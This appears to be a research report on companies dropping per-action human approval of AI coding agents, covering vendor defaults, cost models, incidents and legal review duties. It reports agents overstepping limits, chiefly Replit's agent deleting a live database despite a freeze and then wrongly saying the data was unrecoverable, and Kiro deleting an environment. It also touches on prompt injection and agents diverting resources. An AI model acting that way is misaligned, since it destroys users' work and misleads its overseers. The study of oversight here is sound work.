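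| Week after 22 October | Planned start of the default in most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans |

At launch, a company's administrator had to approve auto mode before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Less than five months later, it was the default for many of the same customers, which Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* on the day of the change. The mode that asked for approval was called "default" until July, when Anthropic renamed it "Manual", according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*.

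Anthropic published its comparison of human and automated review on 7 August, only a week before the August change. The company therefore had evidence for its decision, but it had produced that evidence itself and outsiders had little time to examine it. Users who had chosen bypass mode had no comparable evidence that they were safe without approval.

The new default affected users differently depending on how they had worked before:

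- Someone who had never changed the settings moved from manual approval to auto mode. If they had been reading every prompt carefully, they lost a human check.
- Someone with a broad rule for `python` gained a check, because auto mode sets aside rules that would let the agent run any code.
- Someone who started each session in bypass mode stayed there, because a mode chosen at startup takes priority over the default.

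Automated review is an obvious improvement on bypass mode, but making it the default mostly affects people who hadn't chosen bypass mode. For them, it should be compared with manual approval as they actually practised it.

Anthropic has also encouraged people to switch to auto mode. Users who had set a different default could get a one-time question about switching. In September, Anthropic added a recommendation to Claude Code's usage report, with an estimate of how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled.

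Claude Code no longer waits indefinitely for an answer to some of the remaining prompts. Since September, when an agent in auto mode or bypass mode tries to run a particularly dangerous deletion command, Claude Code waits two minutes for an answer and then denies the command. A setting added in November denies any action that would otherwise wait for approval. Both changes let an unattended agent keep working while denying the actions that no one has approved.

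### Where enterprise customers stood in December 2026

In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and API users to give administrators time to review it. The company planned to make it their default within about a month, and did so by 28 September, about six weeks after it had done so for smaller customers.

By the start of December, Claude Code started in auto mode by default when a developer at an Enterprise customer opened it in a terminal or in VS Code, a popular code editor. An administrator can choose another starting mode or turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. In organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the US health-privacy law, sessions start in manual mode, but developers can still switch to auto mode or even bypass mode.

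For its other apps, however, Anthropic said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their organisations.

A default doesn't show what a company allows in practice. A bank could forbid auto mode on the day it appeared, while a start-up could have run everything in bypass mode for a year. Anthropic advises customers not to use auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations, so a company that accepts the default is still responsible for deciding which operations are sensitive.

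### What early adopters kept for people

The most detailed accounts of companies that gave up routine approval come from Anthropic, which published them to promote auto mode. They describe satisfied customers and no serious failures. They are most useful for showing which decisions those customers still wanted a person to make.

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at the self-driving company Nuro started building his own substitute for it. According to Vorwerck, his program sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Engineers hated approval prompts, but Nuro considered it too dangerous to skip permissions entirely, for security and legal reasons. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode arrived.

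He still reviews some actions himself. When Claude comments on a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to interactive mode and checks each comment before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, so the automated reviewer cannot approve them.

Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, adopted auto mode partly because approval prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks. The company found that auto mode had denied at least one action in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But someone would have to examine the actions to find out how many denials were false alarms and how many harmful actions the reviewer missed.

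Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to prompt injection. He uses auto mode for short jobs such as auditing logs. When a session can change production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on), he turns off auto mode and checks each tool call by hand. He told Vorwerck that the user is ultimately "still responsible for what happens."

Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The company connected Claude Code to its sales, customer-support and data systems, so removing approval prompts affected much more than programming. Evan Magnussen, its platform engineering manager, set his own reviewer not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. He said letting everyone build their own workflows without records of what the agents did would be "very dangerous".

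Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe uses an agent in auto mode to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Engineers review the finished pull requests before the prices are published, but they don't see each action as it happens.

The engineers at Nuro, Gusto and Garner all kept approval for actions that would immediately affect other people, such as messages or production changes. This is sensible because such actions are hard to undo, but it depends on someone anticipating them. Zhou has to know before a session starts that it will involve a colleague, and Kunsman has to recognise when a routine investigation has reached production.

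### OpenAI removed prompts and bypass mode together

OpenAI's own staff also adopted Auto-review quickly. By 30 April 2026, a week after the public release, it accounted for most of the tokens (small pieces of text) that Codex's desktop app processed inside the company. Most employees may not have used it, though, because long unattended tasks process many tokens and are the tasks for which people would choose Auto-review.

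OpenAI described its wider arrangements in May. Administrators require Codex to stay in a sandbox, and employees can't override this, which closes the full-access escape that Trębacz and colleagues had found. The company also lists which internet addresses Codex may and may not reach, and Codex needs approval to reach unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI's published examples of allow rules are much narrower than a rule that allows `python`. One lets Codex view or list pull requests without a prompt, and another lets it read the status and logs of running systems, but neither lets it change anything. OpenAI thus removed many human approvals while restricting which ones users could remove themselves. A company that adopted only the automated reviewer would lack those restrictions.

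### Agents outside coding

Besides Claude Code, Anthropic's February study covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these actions. Customer service, sales, finance, business intelligence and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent.

About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. The 73% figure is the study's closest measure of how common human review is across industries, but it is not an approval rate, because someone who gives detailed instructions or reads the result could count as involved without approving anything.

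People were less involved in complex tasks, even though those tasks had more opportunities for a mistake. People had some role in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

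About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people were involved in these as often as in the other actions, about 2,200 happened without human involvement. The true number could be lower, because companies have more reason to check an email to a customer than a search of their own files.

These percentages come from Claude's classifications of single actions. Anthropic could not see whole sessions on its API, or any review that happened later in a customer's own systems. For example, an insurer might have an agent draft a decision on a claim, then use its own software to send the draft to an employee for review, and the figures would not include that review. The figures also give far more weight to a customer whose agent takes thousands of small steps than to one whose agent does the same job in ten.

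### How much of this can outsiders check?

Most statistics on the removal of approval come from companies that sell agents, and commentators often reuse them. For instance, Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that the picture is more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything", but it bases this on Anthropic's 93% approval rate and February study. Articles like this therefore don't independently confirm Anthropic's findings.

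Independent researchers have studied related behaviour, including in the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* and in He and colleagues' work on code review, but neither study measured how many companies had dropped per-action approval.

Outside researchers can sometimes get usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes projects in which the evaluation organisation METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The groups chose their own questions, while Anthropic kept limited rights to review the results for privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy. A similar project could check how often people use bypass mode, and whether those who stop approving actions manually watch their agents instead.

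Anthropic has also proposed that AI companies publish measurements of how well they oversee their own agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company gives its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor those figures from inside the company. The proposal would cover AI developers but not the much larger number of companies that use their products.

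### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by the coding company Replit. According to his public account, he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back.

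Lemkin had instructed the model to get his approval before each action, but the software around the model did not enforce this, so the agent could run the command without waiting for him.

An enforced approval prompt would probably have helped, because Lemkin was paying close attention and had already said he wanted no changes. But the prompt would have needed to make clear that the command affected the live database, since database commands can look routine.

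Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Replit also worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Unlike approval, separation still protects the live data when a tired user clicks "Yes", because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete the original.

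### The AWS outage involving Kiro

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour disruption at the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, in December 2025. People who spoke to the newspaper said engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon blamed user error rather than AI, saying the engineer had broader access than expected. It said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, and that the disruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one region of mainland China.

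The public accounts don't make clear whether an approval prompt appeared. The engineer may have accepted one, which would mean approval failed, or may have had settings that suppressed it, which would mean approval had been removed. In either case, a prompt that plainly stated the plan to delete a live environment might have prevented the incident, but someone who trusted Kiro's diagnosis could still have approved the deletion.

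The *Financial Times* also reported that such changes would normally need a second person's approval, but that these engineers had not needed it. Amazon later introduced compulsory peer review for access to production systems. This brings in someone who didn't start the task and has no deadline for finishing it, whereas another prompt would go to the same engineer. Narrower access would have helped even if both the engineer and a reviewer had missed the danger.

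Two incidents can't show how often agents cause damage or how often approval prevents it. When an approval prompt prevents damage to a database, there is usually nothing to report.

### Review that companies added back

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon disputed parts of the coverage and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. The reported rule is a form of code review. It would require fewer decisions than approving each action, but those decisions would fall to senior engineers, whose time is hardest to replace.

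Claude Code has also restored some checks. In early June it began asking for approval before writing certain files that can run code, even in a mode that otherwise accepts file edits automatically. An agent that changes one of these files could cause a command to run later, when nobody is thinking about the edit.

Anthropic also became more cautious about some unattended runs, in which a program starts Claude Code and nobody is there to answer prompts. At the end of September it made auto mode the default for some of these runs. A later version returned them to manual mode, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance.

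Another new check lasted six days. On 3 November, Claude Code began to ask before sending a user's account email address over the network through a web or shell command. On 9 November, Anthropic replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal for a much smaller set of commands. According to the release notes, it did this so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop to wait for an answer.

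## Why might a company cut review before that is safe?

Users notice at once when an approval prompt stalls an agent, but they rarely learn what the prompt prevented. A company deciding whether to keep the prompt therefore has to weigh the visible delay against an estimate of its benefit.

### The break-even calculation

Reviewing an action pays for itself when:

p × h × L > c

Here p is prevalence, h is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the loss that each catch avoids, and c is the cost of one review. Herley compares the same things for one user in his argument about rejecting security advice. A company can make this comparison using its own losses and wages.

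Suppose a review takes 8 seconds and the reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour, so each review costs about 22 cents. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the company spends $222 on reviewing for every dangerous action that comes up, whether or not anyone notices it. The cost of each catch is then:

- at a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers: $222 / 0.136 = about $1,630
- at a catch rate of 90%: $222 / 0.9 = about $247

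If the average dangerous action would do $1,000 of damage, the company should drop review at the lower catch rate and keep it at the higher one, even though the agent is equally dangerous in both cases.

The $247 figure is optimistic, because no group in the three approval experiments caught 90% of harmful actions and careful reading takes longer than 8 seconds. With the clearest prompts in the November experiment, people caught about 76% and took a median of 33 seconds. At the same wage and prevalence, each catch would cost roughly $1,210, only a quarter less than with skimming. Careful review's main advantage is that it catches far more harmful actions, so it is worth paying for where a miss would be expensive.

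The 22 cents also leaves out interruptions, idle agents and harmless actions that reviewers block. Including them would raise the break-even point.

### How a low catch rate leads to removing too much

Too many prompts can lower the catch rate, and a low catch rate makes review look worthless. The company then removes the prompts, including the few that deserved careful reading.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents raise 10,000 prompts a month. Of these, 9,900 concern routine work, including eight dangerous actions that would each cost the company $100. The other 100 concern production systems, including two dangerous actions that would each cost $5,000. Overall, 1 in 1,000 actions is still dangerous.

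| Policy | Cost of review | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 10,000 prompts (8 seconds each, 13.6% caught) | $2,222 | $1,469 | −$753 |
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Read only the 100 production prompts (60 seconds each, 90% caught) | $167 | $9,000 | +$8,833 |

A manager who compares skimming everything with reviewing nothing will remove all the prompts and save $753 a month. Carefully reading only the production prompts would be almost $9,000 better, and it would pay for itself even if reviewers caught just 2% of the dangerous actions. But the company's records only cover how well people review when they skim, so the manager won't know how well careful reading works unless somebody tests it.

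Reviewers' catch rate can also change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that reviewers who skim a code change are weighing the effort of checking it against the benefit. It cites research in which people checked an AI system's output more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Most of that research predates agents that work for hours, but it gives a company a reason to try fewer and clearer approval prompts before concluding that people can't review.

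### Losses that fall on other people

A company counts only the losses it expects to bear. Suppose a leak would do $10,000 of damage and the company would pay a tenth of that. Its L is then $1,000, which is too little to justify review at $1,630 per catch but more than enough at $247. A company with inattentive reviewers is therefore more likely to drop a check that its customers would want it to keep.

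Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of verifying a task rises with the verifier's wage and with the time before mistakes show up, and falls with the verifier's experience. If checking a task would exceed a company's verification budget, the company leaves it unverified but may still automate it.

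The budget depends on who pays for failures. Each company chooses the budget B that minimises:

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × N

C(B) is what the company spends on verification, and N is the amount of work it gives to agents. The share of that work that people can reliably verify is s, and τ measures how well the agents' behaviour matches human intentions, from 0 to 1. Together, N, s and τ determine the harm from unverified work, and ℓ is the price the company pays for that harm through lawsuits, insurance or lost reputation. The best verification budget rises with ℓ and N, and falls as agents become better aligned. If ℓ is zero, the company gains nothing by verifying.

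Catalini and colleagues add that verification has benefits a company can't keep to itself, such as tools and safety knowledge that others can use. A company that bears only part of the social cost of failures will therefore verify too little.

These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and the paper does not measure how large the effects are. The paper also assumes that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But the researchers had planted those commands, so the result doesn't show how well an AI reviewer catches mistakes a similar model makes on its own.

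Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a more mixed conclusion in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, agents divert computing capacity from useful work to their own goals, which raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, and each company ignores its own contribution to that risk. He cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of agents harming another company.

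In Pinter's model, more verification doesn't always leave people better off. If every company verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help. Pinter took his parameter values from AI models' answers, so his results are weak evidence of how large either effect is.

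### Costs that arrive daily and harms that arrive late

Even when a company would bear the whole loss, it may underestimate the risk because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a team that answers 1,000 approval prompts a day turns them off, saving about 133 hours over 60 working days. If one action in 200,000 causes a disaster, the team has a 74% chance of getting through those 60 days without one, and the trial would look like a success. But 60,000 actions without a disaster can't rule out a rate as high as 1 in 20,000 at the 95% confidence level. If a disaster cost $2 million, that rate would mean an expected loss of $100 per action, compared with 22 cents for a review.

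The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can come to accept a danger this way. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. NASA had been seeing damaged O-rings on flights for years. The official investigation suggested that managers had knowingly broken rules to launch on time. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she thought so too at first, but changed her mind when she found that the actions she examined as supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

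Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage, judged it acceptable and saw the shuttle return safely, so the next instance of damage seemed less alarming. Sometimes the shuttle flew several times without damage after a fix, which suggested that the problem was over. When damage became frequent, engineers came to treat it as routine.

Money affected which problems got attention. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-ring erosion, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive rocket, while erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". Safety reviews also lost detail as they moved up the organisation. They began as day-long arguments over thick packages of charts and ended as ten-minute reviews of two pages.

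A company that has removed approval prompts may have even less warning than NASA did. Engineers could inspect the O-rings after a flight, but if an agent almost deletes a database, people may never examine what happened.

Both sides of the debate about AI agents have used Vaughan's idea. Johann Rehberger applies it to companies that relax their safeguards because no attack has yet caused widely reported harm (discussed in Willison, 2025). Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, applies it to the reviewers. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says that people asked to approve actions repeatedly start well but soon do a poor job. Both could be right, since a company may get used to careless approval first and then to no approval at all.

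In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes work as having three limits. Crossing one bankrupts the company, crossing another overloads its staff, and crossing the third leads to an accident. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work towards the accident limit, often through small changes that seem sensible to the people making them.

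Backup defences can hide this drift. Rasmussen points out that when people breach one of several defences, nothing visible happens, so the defences tend to weaken together. For example, a developer might let an agent run any Python command without approval because the sandbox blocks internet access. An administrator might then open internet access because developers are supposed to approve commands. Neither change does any harm until a malicious script sends out a password.

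Rasmussen drew his examples largely from accident investigations, including the one into the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which separate departments had each reduced the ship's safety margins. Accident investigations can't show how many organisations reduced their margins in the same way without having an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, but the simulation is built on his theory, so it can't test whether real companies behave that way.

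Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only as long as managers kept up the pressure. He preferred to show people where the limit of safe work was. A company could do this by planting harmless test prompts and telling staff how many they missed.

### Rivals and vendors

Brandwine said Amazon weighs the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind" when it makes decisions about agents. According to Fortune (2026), companies impressed by stories of productivity gains have pushed engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight.

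Competition is especially hard on careful companies if customers can't tell whether work has been reviewed. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a used-car market where buyers can't recognise a bad car. Sellers of well-checked work have higher costs but can't charge more, so cheaper unchecked work drives them out of the market.

Rivalry could plausibly lead companies to drop per-action approval, but the evidence that it has done so is indirect. A manager who sees Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests could conclude that rivals without approval prompts are moving faster, though self-selection may explain much of the difference.

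Companies that sell agents also have a financial interest in longer runs. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that customers are using more agents for more steps, and that the extra tokens per task bring Anthropic more revenue. An agent uses almost no tokens while it waits for approval, so pausing for review can delay that revenue.

A vendor has less incentive to cut review when customers pay a fixed subscription, because longer runs may then raise its costs without raising its income. Anthropic still made auto mode the default on subscription plans first, and stopped charging those users for the extra tokens the automated reviewer uses. It may have expected to gain in other ways, such as by attracting more customers. A vendor would also suffer if its agent caused a well-publicised disaster, so a financial interest in fewer prompts doesn't show that it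 was dishonest in judging whether fewer prompts would be safe.

### Why removing the prompts may be right

A company loses little by removing approval prompts if the people answering them rarely catch dangerous actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed. If each review costs 22 cents and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, keeping those testers as a second check would cost about $39,000 for each additional dangerous action stopped. The same money would pay for 390 hours of other safety work.

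Strict approval can also drive people to use no check at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. If dangerous actions were equally common in every session, even flawless reviewers in the other three-quarters would catch only 75% of them. The automated reviewer caught 89% of the planted commands and 83% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier set from real sessions. Automated review could therefore protect people better than flawless human review, but only if people give up bypass mode to use it, and a new default doesn't by itself make them do that.

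Delay can also do harm, as it did in the Philadelphia drug trial, when a strict stop held up treatment. An agent that waits all night for permission to fix a security flaw leaves the flaw open.

Those arguments are strong when reviewers are skimming and the company has a tested substitute for their review. They don't justify bypass mode on a machine with access to live systems, where nothing replaces human review. They are also weak for the 100 production prompts in the earlier example, which one person could read carefully in under two hours a month.

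Amazon instead keeps a named person responsible for what an agent does, even if nobody approves each step. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record who it was working for. According to The Next Web, Amazon also blocks some destructive actions outright and limits each agent's privileges. Responsibility gives people a reason to set up their agents carefully, but without those technical limits it can't stop a bad command that is already running.

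### What pushes companies to keep review

Liability raises the company's L. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, companies pay for expert reviewers where failures are expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and spend little where harm is diffuse or enforcement is weak. They expect insurance to have a similar effect, because an insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes would want evidence of adequate checks and could charge more without it. They offer no data on whether insurers already do this.

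Customers can push in the same direction by asking suppliers how they control their agents. They are also concerned about AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported "sticker shock" among companies and cited a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40% of respondents had saved less than 10% with AI. This concern is a less reliable source of pressure, because a company that wants lower bills might stop agents from running for hours but might also spend less on review.

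Incidents make a rare loss easier to imagine. A practitioner writing for INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, recalls that after Replit's agent deleted a live database, engineers used "Replit" as shorthand for a set of requirements, even at companies with no connection to Replit. The requirements included sandboxes, limited privileges and explicit approval for destructive operations.

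An incident has less influence when people dispute its cause. According to Fortune (2026), the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document about outages at Amazon's shopping site, and only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon blamed one of the incidents on an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had based on an outdated internal wiki. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, which contradicts the *Financial Times* report of a new sign-off rule. If a company records such events as human error, it may leave them out when it estimates the losses from its agents.

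The effect of an incident can also fade. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's earlier work prescient because of that loss.

### Did removal come too early?

A company cuts review too early if it stops requiring human approval for a class of actions before a substitute has done as well as attentive human review on that class. Attentive review means a competent person has the relevant facts, enough time and no other task competing for their attention. The class matters because a substitute that is excellent at spotting leaked passwords may be poor at judging database changes.

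A company could test this by giving attentive reviewers and the substitute the same mixture of harmless and dangerous actions, then comparing their catch rates and false alarms. If both had a true catch rate of 90%, the company would need to test each on roughly 450 dangerous actions to have an 80% chance of showing that the substitute was no more than 5 percentage points worse. Testing both on the same actions could reduce that number.

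A change can fail this demanding standard and still reduce harm. Replacing a reviewer who catches 14% with one that catches 89% is an improvement even if an attentive expert would catch 95%. The standard is most useful for serious actions, because a company can afford attentive review for those.

| Step | Substitute | Evidence that it matched attentive review |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose bypass mode or broad allow rules before March 2026 | Sometimes a sandbox, often nothing | None published |
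| Claude Code offers auto mode, March 2026 | Automated reviewer | Not shown: it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions |
| Codex offers Auto-review, April 2026 | Sandbox and automated reviewer | Not shown: no comparison with people on dangerous actions |
| Auto mode becomes the default on individual and Team plans, August 2026 | Improved automated reviewer | Not shown: it beat ordinary testers |

The clearest failures came from users, before the vendors changed any defaults. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approval and full access. People who chose full access gave up review without any automated substitute. That choice was much safer for any who ran the agent on an isolated machine, where it could do little damage.

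Anthropic tested its first version of auto mode on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true catch rate could have been from about 70% to 91%. OpenAI's automated reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, but that measures how often it interrupts acceptable work, not whether it catches as many dangerous actions as an attentive person would.

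For the August default, Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The results support this, so the change probably made many inattentive users safer. They don't show that auto mode is as safe as someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

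## Does a legal duty to keep a human reviewer protect the review?

A law can make a company keep a reviewer it would rather do without, but it is much harder to make that reviewer read what they sign. In two US cases, one in mortgage lending and one in health insurance, companies kept producing the signatures the law required after most of the review had stopped.

### Robo-signed foreclosures

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, it usually submits an affidavit, in which an employee swears that they have personal knowledge of the debt.

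Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that his staff brought him 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. That leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Stephan estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit used to seek judgment without a trial. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours, so most of what he signed must have received far less time.

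He compared the figures with GMAC's computer records and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read the other paragraphs, inspect the attached documents or sign in front of a notary. His staff didn't verify the information either, but relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the affidavits. Those lawyers then gave the court affidavits whose value depended on someone at GMAC having checked them. The pharmacist and nurse in the 39-fold overdose trusted each other's checks in much the same way.

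Other signers described similar habits. An employee of OneWest Bank said she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document, according to ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal*. The banks maintained that they had not wrongly evicted anyone. Most of the borrowers probably had missed payments, but judges could not use the signatures to identify the ones who hadn't.

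In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The US housing department's press release, *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012), lists robo-signing among several abuses, so the $25 billion was not for robo-signing alone. A servicer that broke the terms could be fined as much as $1 million for each violation, and as much as $5 million for some repeat violations.

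### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many states also require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests and treatments that didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

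At that pace, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full-time for those two months.

Before batch signing, the expense of review protected patients, though nobody seems to have planned it that way. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list. It estimated that the change would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If each denial had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money. Batch signing made small denials profitable, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

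Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. But the 1.2-second figure came from Cigna's own documents, and the company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It is unknown how many of the denials were wrong, but an outside doctor overturned at least one, for a $350 blood test, seven months after the patient had the test.

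Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023, and a judge let part of the case proceed in 2025. State legislators responded by spelling out the doctor's duty. A 2024 California law allows only a licensed clinician, not an AI tool, to decide that care is medically unnecessary, and requires the clinician to consider the patient's own history. Arizona's 2025 law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws make batch signing harder to defend, but neither sets a minimum review time.

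### What current rules ask for

None of the main rules in Europe, the UK or Singapore requires a person to approve every action an AI agent takes.

| Rule | What a person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee high-risk systems effectively; two people must confirm each match from remote biometric identification | Not yet applicable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in decisions that seriously affect someone, with exceptions | In force |
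| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Have "meaningful human involvement", or the company must offer safeguards such as human review on request | Law |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Approve actions at significant checkpoints | Voluntary guidance |

The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. People must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

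Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent the bias, and a reviewer who knows about it may still have 400 documents to sign. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the duty to support this awareness falls mainly on providers, although both a system's design and the setting in which people use it contribute to the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but has little control over how many cases an employer gives each reviewer. The employer must separately choose competent, trained reviewers and give them authority, but the Act sets no limit on their workload.

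The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 will cover most systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The omnibus also softened a duty that applies more widely. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

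The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but the company must then let them ask for human intervention. The rule concerns decisions about people, so it could cover an agent that rejects a loan application but not one that deletes a test folder.

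A company can't escape the rule by adding a token signature. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that argued it only calculated a score and the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

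This reasoning depends on what the person changes rather than on their job title. But the judgment doesn't specify how often a reviewer must disagree, and frequent agreement is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. The law may also change, since a second omnibus that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

**Singapore's framework**, published in January 2026, is the only one of the four written specifically for AI agents. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where human approval is needed, triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual agent behaviour, or limits set by the user. It comes closest of the four to per-action approval, but only for selected actions.

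Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) defend this selectivity in the Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They write that approving each action becomes impossible as agents' chains of actions grow longer and more complex. They also report signs that per-action oversight is already under strain. Microsoft told the US government that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer prompts, but the experiments on approval support the same conclusion.

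Bengio and colleagues would let companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but a good record on routine work is weak evidence that the agent will handle rare and irreversible actions well.

### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer objections to its software by saying that a person makes the final decision, without fixing the flaws.

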